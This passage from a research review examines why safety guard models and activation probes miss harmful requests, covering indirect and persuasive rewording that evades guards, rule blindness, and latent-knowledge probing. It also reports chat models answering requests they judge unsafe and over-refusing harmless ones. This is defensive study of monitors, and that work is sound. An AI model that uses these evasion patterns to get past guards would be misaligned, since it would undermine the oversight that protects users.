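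A trained probe might do better. Mishra and colleagues tested 15 chat models on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument. The wrapping lowered the AUROC of a detector based on class averages by 0.10 to 0.37 in all 15 models. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class removed this drop, but its advantage was limited to that framing. Over all their reworded prompts, the probe did about as well as a classifier that saw only a general-purpose numerical summary of each text and none of the models' activations.

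Karne's own trained probes caught only 21% and 22% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. But these probes read Gemma's activations, not a guard's. Testing only on requests that Gemma answered selects for ones it represents as less harmful, so the test was harder for a probe on Gemma than it would be for a probe on a guard.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) studies models trained to control robots. Before that training, a linear probe separated harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly. Afterwards, it separated them much less well, especially when the instruction only implied the harm.

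### What steering shows about the fault

To test whether wording directly affects Qwen3Guard's verdict, Karne used half of the requests to compute the average change in the model's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Karne then added this change to the activations for answered indirect requests from the other half, without changing their text. Adding half of the change raised the share flagged from 26% to 91%, and adding all of it raised the share to 100%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

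The later layers of the guard can therefore produce the right verdict when the activations resemble those of a blunt request. An indirect request doesn't produce such activations, so at least part of the failure occurs before the output layer. The experiment can't rule out that the activations from an indirect request also contain some other sign of harm that the guard doesn't use.

Two variations suggest that the guard was responding to bluntness more than to harm. In the first, Karne removed the part of the change that lay along the harm direction. At full size, the remaining change still raised flags to 85% but barely moved the harm reading. In the second, Karne computed the change from 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels, and it raised flags to 96%. That change would probably make the guard flag harmless requests too, although Karne steered only harmful ones. It helps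 explain the misses but wouldn't be a good way to fix them.

### Repairing the guard with rewritten requests

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, again allowing false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows what percentage of answered indirect requests each version caught, and what percentage of each of two kinds of harmless text it flagged.

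| Training data | Harmful requests caught | Harmless indirect text flagged | XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 |

The 98% is partly due to a new shortcut. All the indirect text in that training set was harmful, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of the false alarms this caused and still left recall at 89%. The guard still raises false alarms on XSTest's dangerous-sounding prompts.

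The repair changed the harm reading as well as the verdict. In the original guard, 13% of answered indirect requests had a reading above the threshold. After training on both harmful and harmless rewrites, 95% did, matching the share the verdict flagged. Some of these requests were in the training set, so the 95% figure is optimistic.

This is what a repaired representation would look like, but it doesn't prove that the original was inadequate. Karne's fine-tuning could alter every layer, so it could have changed the activations even if a better readout would have been enough. Training a probe on the same rewrites with the original guard frozen would test this, but Karne didn't train one. The fine-tuning needed little data, which suggests that the guard already had most of the language knowledge required to recognise a harmful aim in indirect wording.

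The repair had a similar effect on Llama Guard 3. Recall on answered indirect requests rose from 5% to 99% with harmful rewrites alone, and was 91% after Karne added the harmless ones. This last version flagged 30% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so the repair led to many more false positives with this guard.

### When the answer depends on a rule

Guards and probes can also fail together when the right answer depends on a rule in the prompt. Sadhu and colleagues call this rule blindness. They fitted a difference-of-means probe to the activations of a small Llama chat model as it read the regulatory cases they had used to recalibrate the guards. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from a different area of regulation, and 0.563 with the rule but no scenario.

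However, these cases don't require a detector to use the rule. A word-count classifier reached 0.931 from the scenario alone, because descriptions of violations use different words from descriptions of compliance. A probe may therefore ignore the rule because it can classify the scenarios without it.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of four cases in which the rule is essential. In one set, a rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant accounts below $1,000 for retail customers and below $5,000 for institutions. A second rule swaps the two limits. The two scenarios describe a retail account and an institutional account, each with a balance of $2,500. The retail account breaks only the first rule, and the institutional account breaks only the second. Every rule and every scenario appears once with each label, so neither predicts the label by itself.

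| Method | AUROC | Sets with all four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard 4B | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe trained on these cases | 0.616 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, neural-network probe trained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict after step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

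Guessing would get all four cases right in 6.25% of sets. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were bound to fail because they have fixed categories and never received the rule, so their scores don't show how they would use one.

Latent Policy Guard is better evidence, since it accepts rules in its prompt. It correctly identified the relevant rule's place in the list 91% to 95% of the time. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that rule with one that allowed the conduct, only 7.1% of its "unsafe" verdicts changed. Deleting the rule changed 44.5%. *LPG* (2026), the paper that introduced this guard, reports a similar weakness in other models. Removing only the violated rule should have made every verdict "safe", but this happened in 36% of cases for DynaGuard 8B, a guard built for custom policies. For the general-purpose Qwen3-4B, the figure was 64% without reasoning and 82% with it.

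The three results for Llama 3.1 8B help locate the fault. A probe trained on the right task did somewhat better than the model's immediate verdict, so the verdict left a little information unused. Letting the same model write out its reasoning helped far more. The model could find the limit for the right type of account and compare it with the balance, but it apparently didn't complete these steps while reading the prompt, in which case a better readout couldn't recover the answer. The reasoning result comes from only 40 sets and one prompt, with a 95% interval of 59% to 85%, but even the bottom of that range is far above the probes' results.

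In an earlier version of this test, Sadhu and colleagues paired each of 208 scenarios with one rule that permitted the conduct and one that prohibited it. Probes trained on these pairs appeared to follow the rules, reaching an AUROC of up to 0.943, but they could have done so by recognising whether a rule was permissive, without comparing it with the scenario.

Models make some use of the rules they are given. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, deleted, swapped or negated the rules in regulatory cases given to five models. The four general-purpose models changed their verdicts in only 7% to 9% of cases, while their accuracy with the original rules was at least 90%. But in cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed the verdict 73% to 100% of the time. Some of that increase is a selection effect, because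 these cases were selected for being sensitive to a missing rule. The prompts also cut rules off after 300 characters, which sometimes removed the part that mattered.

Llama Guard 3 did worse in this experiment even though it now received the rule, in a slot designed for one of its own harm categories. It called nearly everything compliant, so its verdict changed after 1.3% of edits and was right 51% of the time. The other models' internal readings also changed little, by 13% to 23% of their usual size, but only along one direction at the last token.

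At least one failure to follow a rule looks more like a readout problem. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tests a frozen model with two output heads, separate layers that produce different kinds of answer. When the limit for keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, one head still classified six newly prohibited actions as compliant, while the other correctly changed to "unsafe". The second head also flagged six cases of keeping data for 14 days, which the rule allowed, so it may not have been comparing the numbers reliably.

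### Risky topics and harmful actions

Probes can also confuse a dangerous topic with a harmful request. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained difference-of-means probes on five chat models, using obviously harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on new requests from similar broad collections. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair were about the same topic, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware after an attack.

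AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Refitting the thresholds on other pairs still left average error rates of 23% to 33%. Three other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of harmful ones.

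The activations contained more information than these probes had learned to use. Schwarz trained new classifiers on three models, using labels from the pairs, and they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on unseen pairs. This looks like a poor readout by the added probe, not by a guard's output layer. A guard that had learned to distinguish the two kinds of request could easily outperform a probe trained only on broad examples.

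Even the new classifiers may not have learned to recognise harmful intent. Language models had drafted the pairs, and a word-count classifier trained on them reached 0.955. Adding activation-based predictions to text-based ones brought no clear improvement. The score of 0.98 shows that the labels could be recovered from the activations, but much of that information was probably in the wording.

### Telling a poor readout from a poor representation

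A practical test is to collect labelled examples of the kind of text that a guard gets wrong and train a new probe on the guard's activations. An existing harm probe is unsuitable because it may miss the same texts as the guard. The examples should include harmless texts with the same topics and style, and the test set should contain requests that don't appear in the training set in any wording. The guard's verdict should also get a new threshold, fitted to the same examples. It also helps to get a verdict after step-by-step reasoning, either from the guard or, if it can only output labels, from its backbone model.

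| New probe | Verdict after reasoning | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better than the recalibrated verdict | Any result | The readout is poor |
| No better | Much better | The model needs more steps to compute the answer |
| No better | No better | The representation is poor, or the probe is too weak |

Even if the new probe succeeds, it needs a baseline that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on data from industrial machines, compares its probes with probes on an untrained network of the same design. A probe on the trained model could tell whether a machine had a fault 83% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 37% of the time. *FactoryBench* calls this a readout failure. But the probe on the untrained network did just as well, so the first probe may have been reading the raw signal rather than anything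 the model had learned about faults. For text, a word-count classifier can serve as a similar baseline.

If the probe fails, the information may be somewhere else. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that training a language model after pretraining left information at the text's token positions mostly intact, but reorganised information at the answer position and, in some models, made it harder to decode. Researchers should therefore probe the text's own tokens as well as the verdict position, in several layers, and use separate data to choose the position and layer.

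Retraining the probe matters most when comparing a guard before and after fine-tuning. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), old probes stopped working after further training, but a simple linear correction restored them in all nine cases, so the information had moved without being lost. Under a different training method, even newly trained probes did worse, so some of the information had been lost.

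*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports both kinds of damage in guards fine-tuned on harmless data. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, but a measure of the separation between classes in its last layer rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. In Llama Guard 3, the same measure fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A new readout might restore much of WildGuard's performance, but Llama Guard 3 would probably need further training to recover the lost separation.

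## Latent knowledge and elicited output in other language models

Like guards, some other language models seem to have more information in their activations than they express in their answers. Researchers have found similar gaps in general-purpose models asked about facts, tools, speech and the quality of other models' writing. Those models usually had no special training on the question, whereas a guard has been trained on thousands of correct answers to it.

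### Where the idea comes from

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but may not express in its answers. A 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting it out "eliciting latent knowledge". In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need labels. It uses contrast pairs, which are two copies of a statement, identical except that one is described as true and the other as false. Exactly one copy can be right, so the method can look for a direction in the activations that consistently separates the copies, even when the right one is unknown. This would be most useful for questions that people can't answer, and so can't label.

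Probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and several papers compared the difference to deception. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared each model's preferred answer with that of a linear probe on the model's last layer. The probe was trained on labelled question-answer pairs, but the model's prompt contained no examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

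| Questions | GPT2-XL: answer | GPT2-XL: probe | GPT-J: answer | GPT-J: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In "confabulation", the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the model does better on some questions and the probe on others. They use "deception" only for cases where both are confident and only the probe is right, without implying intent. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

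Liu and colleagues conclude that the probes' advantage comes largely from better calibration. As with guards, better calibration raises accuracy only if it corrects a lean towards one answer. The models may have had such a lean on CREAK, where both scored about 50%. A model that called every claim true would get that score if half the claims were true. Villuri and colleagues' small model had a similar lean. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per experiment and think a better one for CREAK probably exists.

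In a side experiment more relevant to guards, they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and asked it the questions directly. The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ. A guard is also fine-tuned on the question it answers, so a probe's advantage over an untuned model isn't a reason to expect the same advantage over a guard.

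### Hidden knowledge as better ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a score ranks answers. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers and $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones. If $S(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$, then

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

is the share of correct-wrong pairs that the score puts in the right order. An external score can use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use its activations. Let $\bar K$ be the average over questions and $E$ the set of all external scores. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score $T$ satisfies

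$$\bar K(T) > \max_{S \in E}\bar K(S) + \Delta,$$

where the margin $\Delta$ rules out chance differences.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. They compared an internal score from a linear probe with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

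The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers to the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine with the same code.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
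| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject all six. Knowledge can therefore be perfect in this sense even if the probe rejects every correct answer.

The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and type of question. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, and it is why Llama's gap is small. No one can compute the maximum over all external scores, so a better way of asking the model might narrow these gaps.

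For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. A guard can't fail this way because it chooses from a few fixed labels that always include "unsafe". Its task is more like P(True), the external score that came closest to the probe.

The definition also applies to guards. If a guard has two labels, each text has one right and one wrong label, so the average $K$ is the guard's accuracy. A recalibrated verdict counts as an external score, so a probe would have to outperform it to demonstrate hidden knowledge. Sawtell, Narendra, Jiao and their colleagues compared their probes only with native verdicts. Jiao and Anderson came closer to this standard because they compared rankings.

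A high probe score is also weaker evidence of latent knowledge for harm than for facts, because a probe can learn more about harm from its training labels. A person's name rarely reveals who they married, so if a probe ranks the right spouse first for someone outside its training data, it is probably using something the model learned. The evidence that a text is harmful is usually in the text itself, and a classifier that only counts words can learn much of it from labels.

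### Stronger baselines, smaller gaps

The gap between the factual knowledge a model encodes and what it outputs looks largest when the baseline is the model's written answers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labels often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text did, especially for less common statistics. A detector that already uses information from the model's output leaves less room for improvement. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to such a detector raised AUROC by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model on a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base. The detector was already nearly perfect on that task. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06.

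Another model's activations are a different kind of baseline. If a probe on model B predicts model A's mistakes as well as a probe on A does, the signal probably comes from the question and not from anything specific to A. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but only when the test was limited to questions where models disagreed. On mathematics they had no advantage even then. The nearest comparison for guards is SIREN, which gained less than a point from using a guard's activations instead of its backbone's.

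Probes for truth also have limited range. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that activations carry information about whether an answer is true, but that probes trained to detect this generalise only to tasks that need similar skills. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, regardless of whether the answer is true. For one kind of false answer, the activations largely overlap with those for correct answers, so standard detectors miss it. These false answers resemble the indirect harmful requests that both Llama Guard 3's verdict and its internal harm reading miss.

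*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains why we should expect to decode a model's refusal from its activations, but not necessarily the correctness of its answer. The model produces the refusal itself, so its late activations must encode it. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent that. Consistent with this, activations predicted correctness at most about three points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

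A guard's verdict is like the refusal in that the last layer must encode it, because the output layer computes it from there. A benchmark's label is more like correctness. It depends on the text and on a policy that the guard may never have received, so the guard's activations don't have to contain it.

### When the labels and the question differ

Some of the largest reported gaps come from models that failed to do the task at all. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, asked models to rate, on a three-level scale, how strongly audiobook readers stressed each word. Software computed the correct labels from the recordings. For Qwen2-Audio, which takes both speech and text, a classifier on the language-model activations was 76.5% accurate, while the prompted model was 39.2% accurate.

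That 37-point gap is weak evidence of hidden information. Labelling every word with the lowest level would have scored 48.0%. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis let the prompted model answer freely on 20 sentences, it mostly repeated the words without labels. They also prompted the instruction-tuned version but trained the classifier on the base version. The classifier was a small recurrent neural network, but its extra power explains little of the gap, because a linear probe reached 74.4%.

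Their results for Qwen3.8 27B, a text model, are more informative because the probe and the prompt use the same model, which could do the task when prompted.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent label in the training data | 62.0 |
| Linear probe on the embedding layer, which has no context | 62.9 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7 |
| Prompted, no examples | 58.6 |
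| Prompted, 500 examples | 62.0 |
| Prompted, 500 examples, recalibrated | 62.3 |

Recalibration recovers 0.3 of the 4.7 points between the best prompted answer and the probe, so the gap isn't mainly a threshold error. The prompted answers do use some context. For words that readers stress in some sentences and not in others, the prompted model with 500 examples separated stressed from unstressed uses with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the probe and 0.52 for the probe without context. Asking the model which words a reader would say longest and loudest didn't help, nor did asking it to compare pairs of words.

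Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the most likely explanation is that the model describes a plausible way to read the sentence, while the labels record how one person read it. Two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels. A guard has the same problem when its policy differs from the benchmark's. The probe learns the definition behind the labels during training, but the prompted model must infer it from a description and some examples.

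Labelling conventions matter in tool use too. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight classes by whether they need outside information, whether they need further processing and whether they change anything in the world. It applies these rules quite literally, so "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user will probably book one. Linear probes on four models got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, and the same models did substantially worse when prompted. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while each prompt contained four examples.

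On requests with deliberately misleading words, the probes outperformed the best text-based classifier by 20 to 24 points, so they weren't relying on wording alone. The activations contained useful information about the request, but the comparison with prompting doesn't show whether the model failed to express that information or was unfamiliar with the rules. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation when a guard applies its own policy, because its developer trained it on those rules.

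### Probes on language models that judge text

A language model that decides which of two answers is better has a job much like a guard's. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, tested such judges with contrast pairs. They presented two texts, added a sentence naming either Choice 1 or Choice 2 as the better one, and saved the activations at the final token in each case. After subtracting the average for each ending, which removes the difference between the words "1" and "2", they fitted

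$$p(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma\left(u \cdot (\tilde{h}_1 - \tilde{h}_2)\right).$$

They also tried a version without labels, which takes the direction along which these differences vary most.

Both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared, and outperformed prompting. On six other datasets, the label-free probe beat prompting for every model except the smallest Qwen. A misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain the difference, because Maiya and colleagues ran each prompted comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which removes a consistent bias towards the first or second choice. The label-free probe also could not have learned the annotators' preferences from examples.

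A researcher could run the same test on a guard by adding "safe" and "unsafe" to the filled template and finding the main direction of difference between the internal representations of the two versions, without using a benchmark's labels. If the resulting probe outperformed the recalibrated verdict, neither a bad threshold nor training on the benchmark's policy could easily explain the gap.

With 5,000 labelled examples, supervised probes even outperformed Gemma 2 judges that Maiya and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same number. This held at all three model sizes, and the advantage was larger for subjective qualities such as coherence than for common sense. The result contrasts with Liu and colleagues' result with GPT2-XL. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes given enough labels, and most current guards have had far more than 5,000, so this result is a poor guide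 to how a probe would compare with a guard on the kind of data the guard was trained on.

The judges also showed little sign of using what the probes had found. When Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the last token's activations at every layer, the judges' F1 changed by at most 0.03. Other directions may carry the same information, as in the experiments on BERT. Alternatively, Maiya and colleagues suggest, the features that assess a stated choice may differ from those that produce one, and their probes read activations after a choice has been stated. A probe at a guard's verdict position avoids this problem because it reads the vector from which the guard generates its label.

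### Recognising a dangerous request and answering it anyway

Chat models do not always act on their own judgement of a request. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral 7B whether harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and ordinary exam questions were unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe prompts flagged (%) | Exam questions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56 | 99 |
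| Mistral 7B, asked directly | 84 | 98 |
| Small neural network on Mistral's activations | 87 | 99 |

The readout gap is only three points, even though the neural network was trained on WildJailbreak and Mistral had only a short instruction. Mistral could state its judgement when asked, but that judgement didn't reliably stop it from answering. When it simply responded to the test prompts, about half of its responses were unsafe.

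*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports a mismatch between a model's activations and its responses. Each request in the study has a background sentence and a question, and either can suggest danger. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5 7B using requests where the two agreed, then tested them on requests where the two conflicted, such as a harmful question in an innocent setting or a harmless question in an alarming one. Probes on the middle layers identified whether the question was actually dangerous almost perfectly, while those on early and late layers did worse. The model gave unsafe answers to 61% of the harmful questions in innocent settings and refused 26% of the harmless questions in alarming ones.

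The near-perfect score may be partly due to memorisation. The benchmark consists of groups of four requests, and its construction suggests that requests in a group share question sentences. If so, the probe could have recognised a question from its training data in a new setting, much as Zhang and colleagues' probes recognised disguised versions of requests they had been trained on.

Neither result transfers directly to guards. Developers train chat models to be helpful as well as safe, and a chat model can detect danger and still answer because other influences on its response are stronger. A guard only judges text, so a conflict with helpfulness is a poor explanation if its activations separate harmful texts from harmless ones and its verdicts don't. The cause must be either how the guard turns its activations into a label or a difference between the label it learned and the one the probe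 learned.

### Decodable from an untrained network

A large gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's doesn't always mean that the model has latent knowledge missing from its output. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added the same vector to its activations at every token of one sentence. The model then had to identify which sentence it was. A linear probe had the same task, using the activations at the last token of the prompt.

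| Stage of training | Probe (%) | Model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

Guessing among nine sentences gives 11.1% accuracy. The early model therefore has a readout gap of 87 points, much larger than any reported for a guard. But the same probe reached 37.2% on the untrained network, with random weights, compared with 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels. The untrained network has learned nothing about sentences or alterations, but the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and the network's architecture carries some trace of it to later positions.

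Training made the location easier to decode, so the architecture doesn't explain the whole 98.3%. The early model may have failed to answer simply because it couldn't yet follow the question. Even the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

A probe trained on enough labels can detect harmful words even from the activations of an untrained network. Probes on guard models therefore need an untrained baseline like the one *FactoryBench* used, and only scores well above that baseline are evidence of latent knowledge.

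### Which reasons for using a probe apply to a guard

For most classification tasks, asking a capable language model is better than training a probe. The main reasons to prefer a probe are cost, distrust of the model's answers, poor calibration, and tasks that are hard to explain.

Cost is a good reason to use a probe in some systems. If a company already runs a chat model, a probe on that model's activations costs almost nothing to run and could replace a separate guard. A probe on the guard itself saves less, because the guard still has to process the text up to the layer the probe reads. These savings would be worth having even if the guard's verdicts were as accurate as the probe's, so they aren't evidence that the guard underuses its representations.

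Of the reasons for probing a model, distrust of its own reports applies least to guards. Researchers use probes to detect deception, or to find out whether a model has noticed it is being tested, because the model's own report may be unreliable. A guard's training rewards it for matching the correct label, not for hiding what it has detected. Someone could tamper with the training data to create a blind spot, but none of the measured gaps requires that explanation. Liu and colleagues' definition would count a guard as deceptive whenever it was confidently wrong and a probe was confidently right. Ordinary mistakes could easily meet that definition, because guards are usually very confident.

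When a user's policy differs from the developer's, the task can be hard to explain to the guard. Labelled examples can convey distinctions that are hard to put in a prompt, and a guard with a fixed policy may not follow new instructions anyway. Training a probe on those examples is then a practical way to adapt the guard. This reason for using a probe is much weaker for the guard's own policy, which it has already learned from labelled examples.

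The results on regulatory compliance clearly show poor calibration, but fitting a threshold to correct it takes fewer labels than fitting a probe. A probe is worth training when the verdict score ranks texts badly.

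## What fine-tuning adds to a guard

SIREN gains less than a point from reading a guard instead of its backbone, which leaves open what fine-tuning changes inside the model. Fine-tuning may teach the model to compute something about harm that the backbone didn't. It may build a readout that connects information the backbone already had to the words "safe" and "unsafe". Or it may fit the model to one policy, including accidental patterns in that policy's labels.

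All of these can happen at once, but they predict different results when a probe and a guard learn from the same labels.

| If fine-tuning mainly | Strong probe on the guard, compared with the backbone | Guard's verdict, compared with a strong probe on the backbone | On unfamiliar kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| creates new information | Better | Better | The verdict keeps its lead |
| builds a readout | About the same | About the same | Both do about equally well |
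| fits a policy and its shortcuts | Better only on similar texts | Better only on similar texts | The verdict may fall behind |

### Equal labels for the probe and the guard

Jiao and Anderson compared probes and guards trained on the same labels, using 9,487 transcripts of AI agents from six benchmarks. The simplest form of their method, TACIT, is a linear probe on one layer of a frozen backbone. The most elaborate form, the multi-layer readout, selects activations from many layers, as SIREN does, and combines several classifiers trained on them. They also fully fine-tuned the same backbones on the same transcripts to write "safe" or "unsafe", making each one a generative guard. The table gives average macro F1.

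| Readout | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Released guard from the same model family, native verdict | 38.4 | 52.2 |
| Released guard, recalibrated on each benchmark | 54.4 | 60.9 |
| Frozen backbone, linear probe | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Frozen backbone, multi-layer readout | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Fine-tuned backbone, native verdict | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuned backbone, linear probe | 84.3 | 85.4 |
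| Fine-tuned backbone, multi-layer readout | 86.5 | 87.0 |

The linear probe beats Qwen3Guard by 42 points, Llama Guard 3 by 29, and AgentDoG, a guard built for agent transcripts, by 18. After recalibration, the probe still leads by 15 to 26 points, even though each guard got a separate threshold for every benchmark and the probe had one for all six. When the probe and the fine-tuned models are trained with equal labels, the fine-tuned models' verdicts beat the probe by 3.5 points on Qwen3-4B and 4.2 on Llama 3.1 8B.

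Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in training data. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 learned to judge messages, and a transcript that includes a payment the user never authorised may contain no message they were trained to classify as harmful. The same backbones write good verdicts on such transcripts after fine-tuning on the right labels, so the released guards weren't held back by having to write a verdict.

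Some of the evidence for underuse still holds. The released guards' activations rank matched pairs of safe and unsafe tool use well, while their verdict scores do no better than chance, so anyone with such a guard and some labelled transcripts has a reason to try a probe. The multi-layer readout also beats the fine-tuned models' verdicts by 2.3 and 1.2 points, with both confidence intervals above zero.

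These last gains may not come from information missing from the verdicts. The multi-layer readout combines several classifiers, which usually helps because their errors partly cancel. A fairer comparison would be with the average verdict score of several fine-tuned models. Threshold errors could also explain part of the gain, since Jiao and Anderson recalibrated the released guards but report no recalibrated verdicts for the fine-tuned models. A single linear probe on the fine-tuned models gains 0.1 points on Qwen3-4B and loses 0.4 on Llama 3.1 8B.

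One weakness of that near-zero result is that the probe was trained on the same transcripts as the fine-tuned model. After three passes over them, the model probably separates those transcripts more cleanly than new ones, which leaves the probe few mistakes to learn from. Training the probe on labelled transcripts that the model hadn't seen would be a better test.

Other details of the experiment suggest that fine-tuning mostly built a readout for information the backbone already contained. It raised the linear probe's score by 3.6 and 3.8 points but the multi-layer readout's by only 0.3 and 1.6, so a classifier that could combine layers could already get much of the linear probe's gain from the frozen backbone. The best layer for a linear probe also moved later, from layer 22 to layer 33 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and from layer 16 to the last of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. We would expect this shift if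 training carried the information up to where the output layer could use it.

The benchmark TraceSafe is an exception. Fine-tuning raised the multi-layer readout's score there by about six points on both backbones, so the model may have learned to compute something new. Many of TraceSafe's unsafe transcripts depend on small mismatches between a tool call and the tool's description. On OpenAgentSafety, fine-tuning lowered the same readout's score by three to four points, but the confidence intervals extend more than five points in each direction. Karne's work on indirect requests gives clearer evidence that training can change a representation, because fine-tuning there moved the guard's internal harm reading along with its verdict.

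When Jiao and Anderson excluded the tested benchmark from training, the multi-layer readout on Qwen3-4B averaged 65.7, AgentDoG scored 61.1, and a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.3. They didn't include the fully fine-tuned models in this test, so it can't show whether those models' verdicts would stay as accurate as a probe's on unfamiliar transcripts.

The large drop from the scores above 80 also makes shortcuts a concern. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that a simple cue may predict a benchmark's labels because it tracks real risk, or only because it tracks differences in how the examples were collected. Giving a probe and a fine-tuned guard equal labels doesn't solve this problem, because both can learn the same cue.

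### Retraining one layer

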